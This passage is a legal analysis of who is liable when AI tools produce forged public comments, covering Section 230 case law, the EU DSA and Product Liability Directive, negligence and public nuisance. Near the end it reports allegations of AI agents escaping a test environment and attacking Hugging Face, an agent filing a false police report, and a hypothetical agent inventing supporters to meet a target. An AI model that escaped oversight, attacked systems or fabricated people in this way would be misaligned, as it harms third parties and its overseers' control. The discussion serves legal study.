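Most disputes about AI concern the third element. The statute defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. A letter can therefore have two providers, and a platform that helped create it can lose immunity even if its customer also helped create it.

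The immunity does not depend on what the service knew. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), an anonymous user posted advertisements for T-shirts that made light of the Oklahoma City bombing, and gave Kenneth Zeran's phone number for orders. Zeran complained to AOL, but more advertisements appeared. The Fourth Circuit held AOL immune, and other appeals courts have followed it. The same rule could protect the supplier in the previous section that ignored 40 signed statements from people who had never agreed to send a letter. A state law could make suppliers liable after such a warning, but Section 230 would override it wherever the letters counted as someone else's information.

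Both providers and users of online services can claim the immunity. In *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006), California's Supreme Court applied it to a woman who reposted another person's article in online newsgroups. A consultant who only forwarded letters that other people wrote might therefore be immune, but one who commissioned the forgeries helped create them.

### When a service helps to create the content

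The leading case on the third element is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). Roommates.com matched people who had a spare room with people who wanted one. Before searching, users had to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, and choose from menus what they would accept in a housemate. Two fair housing groups argued that this was illegal discrimination.

The Ninth Circuit held that the site was not immune for the questions, or for the profiles and searches it built from the answers, because it had required users to supply the allegedly unlawful information. It was immune for what users chose to write in a blank box. The court's test was whether a service "contributes materially to the alleged illegality". Under that test, a website keeps its immunity if it corrects the spelling in a user's message, but loses it if it deletes the word "not" from a message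 saying that somebody did not steal an artwork, because the deletion creates the libel.

To apply this test to a fabricated comment, a court must first decide what makes the comment unlawful. Usually it is that the person named at the bottom did not agree to send it, which turns an otherwise lawful argument, such as one against heater fees, into a forgery. A company could therefore write the whole letter and still argue that it contributed nothing to the illegality. That argument fails if the company also made up facts about the sender, such as a pension too small to pay for a new heater.

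### The exceptions

Section 230 does not limit federal criminal law. A federal prosecutor can charge a platform with making false statements or conspiring to defraud an agency, and the platform cannot claim immunity on the ground that its customer wrote the letters. Section 230 has no matching exception for state crimes, and it blocks liability under any inconsistent state law. That can include California's impersonation and unfair competition laws and its new section 8319, as well as New York's business fraud law.

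Another exception preserves intellectual property law, and appeals courts disagree about its scope. The Ninth Circuit limits it to federal rights such as copyright and trademarks. In *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021), the Third Circuit held that it also covers a state law claim over the use of a person's likeness. The claimant was a television newsreader whose photograph had appeared in a dating advertisement. A person whose name appears on a forged letter might therefore be able to bring a claim in Pennsylvania that Section 230 would block in California. But the newsreader's likeness had commercial value, and most people would struggle to show that their names do.

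The remaining exceptions, for electronic privacy and sex trafficking, have no obvious bearing on public comments.

### Two rulings on the same day

On March 24, 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg of the federal court in San Francisco ruled in two cases about fraudulent advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. In both, scammers had used the names of real financial professionals to promote Chinese penny stocks, then sold their own shares at the inflated price. Meta, which owns both services, claimed immunity in each case, losing one motion and winning the other.

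In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors alleged that the scammers had made the advertisements with Meta's tools. One tool, Advantage+ Creative, uses generative AI to write new text and alter images. The scammers allegedly produced at least 86 versions of an advertisement featuring Savita Subramanian, a well-known market analyst at Bank of America. According to the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026), a Reuters journalist tested the tool by asking it to write an advertisement about making 10% weekly returns. The tool did so and added more, including a promise of "steady weekly income with our proven system". Seeborg accepted that the tool would not have produced such language without a scammer's prompt, "but that language is still the creation of Meta". Under the order, as quoted on Tushnet's blog (2026), Section 230 lets a service "structure the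 information provided by users" but not create the information itself.

In *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (N.D. Cal. 2026), the professionals whose names the scammers had used sued Meta. They alleged that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements, but not that Meta had helped to make them. Judge Seeborg held that Section 230 barred most of their claims, because the scammers alone had chosen to use the claimants' likenesses and invent their endorsements, and Meta's tools for distributing advertisements were "content neutral". The claimants also argued that misuse of a person's identity fell under Section 230's exception for intellectual property claims, but this failed under the Ninth Circuit's narrow reading of the exception. Seeborg gave them 21 days to amend their complaint.

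Both rulings took the claimants' allegations as true, so neither established what Meta's tools had done, but together they offer a fairly clear guide. *Suddeth* is closer to the typical forged comment, because the wrong was using real people's names without permission. *Bouck* becomes relevant when an AI model also writes the false statements. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) describes a trend in that direction, with courts increasingly reluctant to dismiss cases early when AI tools allegedly contributed to unlawful content.

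### Tool makers that work with wrongdoers

A company can also lose immunity through its dealings with the people who create the content. EZ Lynk sells a system that lets drivers install software to change how their vehicles run, and some of that software switches off emissions controls. The federal government brought a civil suit against EZ Lynk, and the trial court dismissed it under Section 230. In August 2025 the Second Circuit, whose rulings bind federal courts in New York, revived the suit. The government had alleged that EZ Lynk recruited makers of the illegal software and worked with one of them about two years before launching its system.

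Eric Goldman, a law professor who tracks these cases, criticises the *EZ Lynk* ruling in his blog post *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*. He argues that all app stores help developers to make compatible apps, so the court's reasoning could make any of them liable. An advocacy platform gives similar help when it shows a customer how to upload a list of names. But if its staff helped a customer to fill in missing consent records, they would be contributing to what made the letters unlawful, and *EZ Lynk* would be a strong precedent against the platform.

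Goldman's roundup also covers *Doe v. City of Warwick* (2025), which involved Tip411, a service that passes anonymous tips to the police, much as an advocacy platform forwards citizens' messages to a public body. A man alleged that somebody had sent false tips about him and that officers had confronted him aggressively as a result. A federal judge in Rhode Island refused to apply Section 230, reasoning that the man was suing over the service's design and lack of warnings. Goldman calls the ruling "clearly wrong" because Section 230 protects companies that simply carry messages. Other courts may well agree with Goldman.

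### Chatbots

Developers have mostly avoided testing whether Section 230 immunity covers a chatbot's own words. When the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely linked him to embezzlement, the company relied on ordinary defamation law and won. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* suggests that OpenAI had little reason to risk an unfavourable ruling on Section 230 when it could win on other grounds.

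In a similar case, the activist Robby Starbuck sued Google over output from its Bard chatbot that falsely accused him of sexual assault. Google sought an early dismissal, but in July 2026 the Delaware Superior Court let the suit continue in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026). Judge Meghan Adams said that the early stages depended on ordinary defamation precedents, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

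Most experts who have commented publicly think Section 230 does not protect chatbots, and so do Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, the two legislators who wrote it. A lawyer interviewed by Fortune (2025) said that the protections "almost certainly do not extend to AI-generated content", though Congress has not passed any of the bills that would confirm this. But a platform does not always lose its immunity by using AI. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) cites a 2024 ruling that X kept its immunity when it used AI to moderate posts. An advocacy platform could therefore use AI to look for forged letters without becoming their author.

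### Is the person who writes the prompt the real author?

AI companies can argue that a model only carries out its user's instructions. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, who criticise *Bouck*, point out that a generative tool works the same way whether or not the user's purpose is lawful, and that its output depends on what the user asks for. On this view, an AI writing tool is as neutral as the algorithms in *Suddeth*.

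An older case, *Carafano v. Metrosplash* (2003), gives this argument some support. Somebody created a dating profile in the name of an actress, Christianne Carafano, without her knowledge. The site had supplied a detailed questionnaire with multiple-choice answers, but the Ninth Circuit held that it was immune because the impostor had chosen the answers.

But a language model can add false statements of its own, which the questionnaire did not. The statute also covers anyone responsible "in part", so the developer may still be an author of the reply even if the platform wrote the prompt. The statute's list of software that counts as part of an online service includes tools that choose, analyse, organise or translate content, but does not mention tools that write new content.

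Daily Journal argues that if false information did not exist anywhere until a chatbot produced it, the developer should not be able to defend itself by saying the model merely remixes what other people wrote in its training data. A pensioner's heating bill invented by a model is false information of this kind.

The strength of the argument depends on the prompt. Suppose a platform asks for a letter from Ana Ruiz, aged 71, who lives on a small pension and can't afford a new heater. If the model only turns those details into sentences, the platform made up everything false in the letter. If the platform instead asks for 500 letters from different local residents, the model has to invent the residents, and under the reasoning in *Bouck* those inventions are at least partly the work of the company that runs the model.

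### Four things a platform might do

A platform's immunity is clearest when it passes on a letter its user wrote. If a consultant writes 8,000 forged letters and the platform only delivers them, the consultant provided the information. The platform would probably keep its immunity even if the recipient complained, unless it had worked with the consultant on the fraud.

A platform is the author of a template it offers, but a lawful argument against a rule is still lawful in a template. If a user signs the template with somebody else's name, the user supplies the false part, as in *Carafano*. The platform is in a weaker position if the template includes a fixed sentence such as "I have lived in this district for 20 years", because anyone who uses the template must make that claim, much as users of Roommates.com had to answer its questions.

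A platform that generates a different letter for each name usually creates much more of the content. It probably isn't immune for letters that include invented personal details. It has a better argument for immunity if the letters differ only in wording. A claimant would say the variation made the forgeries believable, and California's online impersonation law requires an impersonation to be credible. The platform would reply that only the names made the letters unlawful. Courts have not settled that point.

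Whoever signs a person's name to a letter without consent creates the falsehood. A platform that signs letters with names from its own database cannot claim that the people named provided the letters, because they did not write or approve them. It also could not easily claim that somebody else provided the list of names. In *Riganian v. LiveRamp* (2025), a federal judge in California treated a data company as the provider of the profiles it had compiled and sold.

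The answer changes if the customer uploads the names and says that everyone agreed. Software that merges a list with a letter works the same way for honest and dishonest customers, so the platform could rely on *Suddeth*. CiviClick described itself as a conduit in North Carolina, but in Southern California it contacted people from its own database, so Section 230 would be a much weaker defence there if any of the letters turned out to be forged.

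### The model developer

The developer's liability depends on whether its model wrote anything false. If the platform asks the model for a general letter against the heater rule and adds the names later, the model wrote only a lawful opinion. A court might hold the developer immune because someone else supplied the false names, or might simply find that the developer did nothing wrong.

The developer is more exposed to liability if the model invents residents and their circumstances. It can still cite the prompt and the platform's decision to send the text to a public body. A novelist or a teacher might also ask for the same 500 letters as fiction. This may help the developer more in disputing what it knew than in claiming immunity, because it is responsible "in part" for the text whatever the user does with it.

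A developer that releases a model for download might not qualify for the immunity, because the platform runs the model on its own servers and the developer may not be providing an online service. But the developer also does not generate the letters, which makes it harder to prove that it did anything wrong.

### The European rule

Under Article 6 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), a hosting provider, meaning a company that stores information at a user's request, is not liable for unlawful content if it does not know about the content and acts quickly to remove or block it once it does. For damages claims, it can also lose the exemption if it was aware of facts that made the illegality apparent. Courts may still order it to stop an infringement.

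The main difference from Section 230 is that a European platform can lose its exemption by ignoring a warning. If it received the 40 signed statements and left the letters on its public campaign page, it would probably lose its exemption for those letters, whereas an American platform could remain immune.

Email is harder to fit into the European rules, because a host cannot take down a message that somebody has already received. The DSA separately exempts services that only transmit information. That exemption does not apply if the service chooses the recipient or alters the content, and advocacy software often does both.

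On May 28, 2026, a regional court in Munich ruled against Google over its AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above search results (LG München I, 2026). Two publishing companies had found that searching for one of their names with the German word for "scam" produced a summary describing the business as known for dubious practices. Google's AI also linked the publishers to unrelated companies. The publishers complained to Google in February, and three weeks later Google asked them for more information.

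The court held that the summaries were Google's own statements, so Google could not use the hosting exemption. The AI had answered the question in its own words and under its own headings, and made claims that did not appear in any of the linked pages. The court added that only Google could influence how its AI worked. If Google were not responsible, the publishers might have no effective remedy, because the people who wrote the linked pages had never made the claims. Google argued that users could check the links, but the court replied that the chance to disprove a statement does not normally excuse the person who makes it.

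Google now risks a fine of up to €250,000 each time it repeats the prohibited claims. *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (The Decoder, 2026) reports Google's statement that the summaries are meant to "reflect" information already on the web. Xpert.Digital (2026) reports that the company intends to appeal. The ruling is an interim injunction from a court of first instance and did not award damages. The court left open whether a company must check its AI's statements before anyone complains, because the publishers had already complained.

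The judgment supports treating a platform's AI-written letters as the platform's own content. But readers of an AI Overview can see that Google is presenting it, whereas a board member who reads a forged letter sees only a resident's name. Still, German law has long protected people from having invented statements attributed to them. In 1973 Germany's Constitutional Court upheld damages for Princess Soraya, the former wife of the Shah of Iran, over an interview that a magazine had made up.

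| What the platform does | Section 230 | EU hosting exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts a letter the user wrote | Immune, usually even after a warning | Exempt until it knows the letter is unlawful |
| Offers a template | Usually immune for what the user adds | Exempt for what the user adds, but not for the template |
| Generates a different letter for each name | Probably not immune for facts the AI invents | Probably not exempt |
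| Attaches names without consent | Not immune if it chose the names | Not exempt if it chose the names |

### Losing immunity does not create liability

A claimant who defeats a Section 230 defense must still prove that the defendant is liable under some other law. Roommates.com lost its immunity in 2008 but won the case in 2012, when the Ninth Circuit held that fair housing law did not apply to the choice of a housemate.

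The investors in *Bouck* had a similar experience. They overcame Section 230 by arguing that Meta helped write the fraudulent advertisements. Meta responded that this made the case a dispute about its own false statements in connection with buying shares, and that a 1998 federal law bars most state-law class actions of that kind. Seeborg agreed and dismissed the case on June 11, 2026. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* on Eric Goldman's blog reports that another judge followed this ruling in two related cases in July.

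That law would not affect a case about public comments, but proving knowledge could be just as difficult. In his March ruling, Seeborg found it plausible that Meta knew about the fraud because the advertisements were "facially ridiculous". They claimed that Bank of America's analyst was giving away stock tips that would earn several times the market's annual return every day. An ordinary letter about the cost of a heater would not show such obvious signs of fraud.

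Meta had also argued that it knew nothing because software had reviewed the advertisements. Seeborg rejected this because Meta had chosen to rely on software. Goldman objects that the judge did not properly consider when a company knows what its machines have processed. The question matters for AI developers because they often use automated systems to look for misuse. If such a system flagged an account for writing as hundreds of different residents and no employee read the alert, a court following Seeborg might still find that the developer knew about the misuse. Like other rules based on knowledge, this approach could discourage developers from checking.

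Losing the immunity still harms a defendant, because the case can then move on to the exchange of evidence. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (Nguyen, 2026) that Meta could not immediately appeal rulings that denied it immunity under Section 230. An advocacy platform sued in federal court in California might therefore have to hand over its consent records and prompts long before an appeals court considered whether it was immune.

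## Can the model or the platform be treated as a defective product?

A claimant who accuses a supplier of helping a fraud usually has to prove what the supplier knew. Product liability is a form of strict liability, so it does not require that proof. American courts have begun to let product liability claims against AI companies go ahead, mostly over suicides and violence. Fabricated comments are a much harder case, because the software usually does what its user wants and a forged letter does not physically injure anyone.

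### What counts as a defect

Strict product liability took its modern form in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), in which a piece of wood flew out of a home power tool and struck its user on the head. California's Supreme Court wanted manufacturers to bear the cost of such injuries instead of people "powerless to protect themselves", as SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* recounts. Courts recognise three kinds of defect, and advocacy software could in principle have any of them:

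- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a crack in one bottle. In software, a bug might send letters for people who had clicked "no".
- A design defect makes every copy dangerous. The platform's software might send letters to a public body without ever asking the people named on them.
- A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a danger they might not notice. The platform might not explain to customers that someone who once signed a petition about energy has not agreed to every later letter.

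A better warning would only prevent honest mistakes. A consultant who plans to forge letters already knows they are fake, and the people whose names are used never see the software's instructions.

Design claims are therefore the most promising. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a case about a loader that injured its operator, California's Supreme Court set out two alternative tests. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits, given how serious and likely the harm is and what a safer design would cost. Once the claimant shows the design caused the injury, California makes the manufacturer prove its benefits outweigh its risks. Many other states require the claimant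 to show that a reasonable alternative design existed.

### Is software a product?

Courts traditionally limited strict liability to physical goods. The lawyers Berbari and Laws cite a federal court in Kentucky that refused in 2000 to treat the ideas and expressive content of video games as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a guide to wild mushrooms. The Ninth Circuit held that the book's information was not a product, so the two could not hold its publisher strictly liable.

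The leading decision on AI is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself following long conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters. The company argued that it provided a service, but a federal judge in Florida held that the app was a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". The alleged defects included that it didn't check users' ages and had no way to exclude indecent content. The company agreed to settle in January 2026, according to the law firm McGuireWoods, so no jury or appeals court considered the claims.

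Under *Garcia*, a complaint about how advocacy software works has a better chance of counting as a product claim than a complaint about expression. For example, a claimant who objects that the software sends letters without asking the supposed senders has a better chance than one who objects that the letters contain misleading arguments.

Commentators disagree about how far *Garcia* will reach. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) presents it as confirmation that courts are extending to AI systems the focus on platform design that they developed for social media. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, warns that early victories like this one may give claimants "false hope".

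The next important rulings may come from San Francisco. In February, a California judge, Stephen Murphy, ordered the coordination of lawsuits against OpenAI in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) puts their number at twelve. OpenAI maintains that ChatGPT is a "software based service". Google similarly argued in May, in a case about a suicide, that a chatbot's changing outputs were unsuitable for product liability, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). As of August 2026, no American appeals court had decided whether an AI-generated answer is a product, according to the newsletter writer scenarica in *The Warning Label*. Congress could settle the point by passing the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products.

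### When the tool does what its user wants

Most product claims involve something that went wrong for the user, but a consultant who asks a model for 8,000 forged letters and gets them has no such claim. Courts have often rejected claims over products that worked as intended when criminals used them. In *Patterson v. Rohm Gesellschaft* (1985), a robber had shot a shop assistant, and a federal court in Texas refused to treat the revolver as defective merely because criminals could use it.

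The supplier can also argue that the user's misuse, not the product, caused the harm. OpenAI argues this in *Raine*, one of the San Francisco cases, where it blames a teenager's suicide on his misuse of ChatGPT (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*).

However, misuse does not necessarily excuse a manufacturer that could have foreseen it. In *Collins v. Navistar* (2013), a boy threw a lump of concrete from an overpass through a truck's windscreen, badly injuring the driver. A California appeals court held that the boy's crime did not automatically excuse the truck's manufacturer, because it is foreseeable that objects will hit a windscreen.

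A platform that lets customers upload lists of names can easily foresee forged consent, especially after lead generators invented millions of consent records in 2017. The developer of a general model can foresee forged letters only as one of many possible misuses, along with blackmail notes and fake school absence letters. Because the model can write almost anything, a duty to design against every foreseeable misuse would be almost unlimited.

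### The developer as a component supplier

The developer can argue that its model is only one part of the platform's product. A component maker is generally liable only if the component itself is defective and causes the harm, or if the maker substantially helped to integrate it into the finished product and the integration caused the defect.

*Garcia* shows what the second situation might look like. Garcia also sued Google, alleging that it had contributed technology to Character.AI and provided specialised computing services the app needed to run. The judge allowed the claim against Google as a component manufacturer to proceed, but accepted that publishing similar technology would not have been enough by itself. AI Laws' *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* concludes from the ruling that existing law is flexible enough to deal with harm from AI. But Google's alleged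 role was much larger than that of a developer selling text to thousands of customers through the same API. If the developer's engineers had helped the platform build a tool for generating fake local residents, the comparison with Google would be much closer.

The first situation could arise if the model adds facts that nobody requested. Suppose a real supporter writes that heating is expensive and asks for help with the wording. The model turns this into a letter from a pensioner who had to choose between heat and medicine, and the supporter sends it without reading it properly. The tool did not do what its user wanted, and the fault may lie in the model. But the letter is not a fabricated comment, because the person named on it did send it.

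### A platform that sends letters without confirming consent

The strongest design claim is against the platform. In the invented example, suppose the customer uploads 20,000 names, and the software sends a letter for each one as soon as the customer presses a button. A claimant could propose a simple alternative, in which the software emails each person their letter and sends it to the public body only if they click to approve it.

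At a cent per message, this would cost $200, compared with the platform's fee of $120,000. It would also lose 3,600 genuine letters if 30% of the 12,000 willing senders never clicked. It would not stop every forgery, because a forger can supply email addresses it controls. If the forger did this for 2,000 of the 8,000 forged names, the public body would receive 10,400 letters in total, and 19% would be forged instead of 40%.

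The platform would argue, reasonably, that losing 3,600 real people's views is a serious drawback. But it could reduce the loss by sending reminders and requiring confirmation only for uploaded names, since someone who writes a letter on the platform's own page and presses "send" has already approved it. With those changes, the alternative design would probably pass the risk-utility test.

The consumer expectations test is less predictable. The platform's customers are campaigns, which may expect the software to send whatever they upload. The people named in the comments are more like bystanders, and most would expect software to ask them before writing to a public body in their name. California's Supreme Court allowed bystanders to use strict liability in *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), but in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994) it limited the consumer expectations test to products whose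 safety jurors can judge from everyday experience. The article *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that the claimants in *Raine* rely on this test, so the coordinated cases may show whether it works for AI.

Even if the claimant wins this argument, the platform might argue that it provided a service by running the campaign. That defense would be more convincing if the platform had recruited the senders, as CiviClick did in Southern California, than if it had only supplied software.

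### The missing injury

The design claim will probably fail because of the kind of harm involved. Strict product liability covers injury to people and damage to property other than the product itself. The economic loss rule excludes purely financial losses, such as the staff time a public body spends checking letters. Embarrassment at finding one's name on a forged letter isn't a physical injury either. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written from the defence side, reports that New York product claims failed for lack of physical injury.

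Air pollution can cause physical injury, but a resident who sued over it would struggle to prove that forged letters changed the board's vote. In a product claim, the resident would also have to prove that the software's missing confirmation step led to the forgeries.

The economic loss rule offers less protection to a supplier that lies. In *Robinson Helicopter v. Dana* (2004), California's Supreme Court held that the rule did not bar a helicopter manufacturer's fraud claim against a company that had supplied clutches with false certificates about how it had made them. A lead generator's invented consent record is much like a false certificate, so a platform that bought such records could sue for fraud even if no one was physically injured.

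*Nippon Life v. OpenAI* is the pending case closest to fabricated comments. An insurer alleges that a person without a lawyer used ChatGPT to conduct litigation against it, and that OpenAI is liable for abuse of process, interference with a contract and practising law without a licence. Like a public body that receives fabricated comments, the insurer had to deal with AI-written documents that somebody else submitted. The insurer does not allege a defective product. Epstein Becker Green's *Built to Blame* explains that the suit treats OpenAI as the provider of a professional service. This approach may help the insurer avoid some limits of product liability, but it must still show that OpenAI, and not just its user, abused the legal process.

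### The new European directive

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems, whether customers install it or use it over the internet. The directive applies to products that companies place on the market after December 9, 2026, and a 1985 directive continues to govern older ones. It does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

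The preamble distinguishes software from information, which is not a product. The EU's Court of Justice had made a similar distinction in *Krone* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had advised readers with rheumatic pain to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A forged letter would probably count as information too, but the software that wrote or sent it would be a product.

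A model can also be a component under the directive, because components include software and digital services that a product needs to function. If a defective model makes the platform's software defective, the developer can be liable as well as the platform. The developer has a defence if the fault lay in the platform's design or instructions. That defence would usually succeed in a case about missing consent checks. A company cannot reduce its liability to the victim merely because a third party's act also contributed to the damage.

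The rules on evidence would help people who cannot see a company's records. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must also presume a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, or failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may need to show only that a defect or its causal link to the damage is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

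Consent logs and prompts could show a victim how their name came to be on a letter, but the directive's closed list of damage leaves out most of the harm that fabricated comments cause. The list covers death and personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, and loss of data not used for professional purposes. According to the preamble, pure economic loss and privacy infringements do not trigger liability on their own. Only natural persons can claim, so a public body could not sue for its own costs under the directive. Someone who developed diagnosed depression after neighbours harassed them over a forged letter might have a claim if they could show that the software was unsafe and caused the depression.

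EU countries must write the directive into national law by December 9, 2026. Germany's justice ministry published a draft in September 2025 that would replace its 1989 product liability act. In a country that misses the deadline, people generally cannot rely directly on the directive against a private company, though courts must interpret existing law in line with it where they can. Countries generally cannot depart from the directive's rules. A parliament that wanted companies to pay for corrupting a public process would have to write a separate law.

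### Negligence

Negligence doesn't require a product, so it can cover a platform's services as well as its software. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached that duty and thereby caused a loss. In California, people are generally responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care. But they ordinarily have no duty to protect others from a third party's wrongdoing. As the state's Supreme Court explained in *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), this changes if the defendant has a special relationship with the victim or the wrongdoer, or helped to create the danger.

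Courts disagree about when a technology company creates a danger by leaving out a safeguard. In *Modisette v. Apple* (2018), a driver on a FaceTime video call hit a family's car and killed their five-year-old daughter. The family argued that Apple had designed a feature to block drivers from making such calls but left it out of the phone. A California appeals court held that Apple owed them no duty. In *Maynard v. Snapchat* (2022), a driver had allegedly sped to record a high speed with the app's "speed filter". Georgia's Supreme Court, by contrast, held that a manufacturer's duty to design its product with reasonable care could extend to foreseeable misuse that injured someone else.

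A platform without a confirmation step resembles Apple if it only fails to prevent a customer's fraud. It is closer to Snapchat if its design encourages the fraud, for example by rewarding customers for the number of letters they send while letting them skip the consent check. The model developer is usually further removed from the harm than Apple or Snapchat was, because the platform decides whose names to use.

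Lawsuits over violence linked to AI are now testing this duty. Courthouse News reports that Judge Seeborg, who decided the Meta advertising cases, let a federal suit over a woman's killing and her son's suicide continue alongside a state suit over the same deaths. He ruled only on whether the federal court should wait. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* covers a Florida case over a mass shooting at a university, in which OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack. Mondaq notes that courts have not adopted a general duty for AI companies.

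A narrower theory is negligent entrustment, the rule that makes someone liable for lending a car to a driver they know is drunk. Edelson's *Complaint* (2026) includes this claim, along with negligence and defective design, on behalf of a woman who says a ChatGPT user harmed her. The theory would fit a developer that kept serving an account after a detailed warning, but not one that had no warning.

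A court would also have to decide what careful developers do. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most initiatives to manage AI risks remained voluntary. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but these concern the risks of increasingly capable models and offer little guidance on customers who send letters in strangers' names. A court can still find a developer careless when there is no common practice. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court blamed tugboat owners for not carrying working radios even though few others did. Courts often compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent, and sending a confirmation email costs little.

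The economic loss rule also restricts negligence claims. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), local businesses sued over customers they lost when a storage well leaked for nearly four months and thousands of people temporarily left their homes. California's Supreme Court held that the businesses could not recover purely economic losses, partly because it saw no clear way to limit the number of possible claimants. That would be even harder with a rejected air pollution rule, which could affect millions of people.

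### Public nuisance

Public nuisance law allows the state to sue over harm to the community as a whole. The state can seek abatement, a court order making the defendant remove the problem, without proving how much each resident lost. Many states define a public nuisance as an unreasonable interference with "a right common to the general public". The right to have a public body hear from real people fits those words reasonably well. Abatement could require the defendant to pay to verify the comments and run the process again.

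California's statute is narrower. It defines a nuisance as something that harms health, offends the senses, obstructs the free use of property or blocks a public place such as a street or waterway. A public nuisance must affect a community or a considerable number of people. Forged letters do not obviously do any of these things. The state might argue that a flood of messages obstructs a public body's use of its email system, but *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003) would weigh against that argument. In that case, a former employee had sent critical emails to as many as 35,000 Intel workers. California's Supreme Court held that this was not a trespass against Intel's computers, because the messages had neither damaged them nor impaired how they worked. Nuisance is a different claim from trespass, but 20,000 short emails would likewise put little strain on a modern server.

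The state would also have to show that a supplier did more than sell a tool. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court upheld nuisance liability for companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. The companies later settled for $305 million. A platform that advertised a way to add signatories without asking them could be in a similar position, but one that sold ordinary advocacy software would not. But in 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million judgment against the opioid manufacturer Johnson & Johnson and declined to extend nuisance law to the sale of lawful products.

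California is now testing the theory against an AI developer. Barmann (2026) reports in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* that Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on November 16, 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns cybersecurity and alleges that in July hundreds of AI agents escaped OpenAI's test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. The state also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

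Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, OpenAI knew its models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. According to the complaint, OpenAI deliberately left out or removed protections it uses in its public models. The state argues that governments and businesses should not have to pay to protect themselves against a company's unsafe experiments. An air district that has to verify thousands of emails could make a similar argument about advocacy platforms.

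But OpenAI was running these agents itself, so no customer's decision came between the company and the attack. Breaking into computers also interferes with property more plainly than sending unwanted letters does. If California wins, the judgment could help it sue a company whose own agents forge comments, but it would help less in holding a developer responsible for a customer's forgeries. The suit also relies on the unfair competition law, under which the state can seek penalties even if its nuisance theory fails. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that Bonta also accuses the company of stonewalling the state's investigations.

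### When the defendant blames the AI

An AI agent might forge comments without being asked to. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a lawsuit against five AI companies, several nonprofits allege a similar incident, in which an AI agent acting without human control submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police. A company whose agent did this might argue that the AI had acted autonomously.

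Since January 1, 2026, California has barred defendants in civil cases from arguing that an AI autonomously caused the harm. The governor approved the rule, *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in October 2025, and it is now section 1714.46 of the Civil Code. It covers any defendant that "developed, modified, or used" the AI, which can include a developer, a platform, a consultant or a client that uses the AI itself. TechNet, a technology trade group, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

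The law bars the defense that the AI acted on its own, but it doesn't make anybody liable. The defendant can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted". Suppose a consultant tells an agent to find 20,000 supporters, and it invents 8,000. If a person whose name it used sues, the consultant cannot blame the agent's autonomy, but can still argue that it had no reason to expect invented supporters, or that the platform had disabled a check that would have caught them. That argument would be weak if the consultant had set a target and never looked at how the agent met it.

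The excuse might have failed even without the new law. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had misinformed a passenger about a discount for bereaved travellers, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate the passenger.

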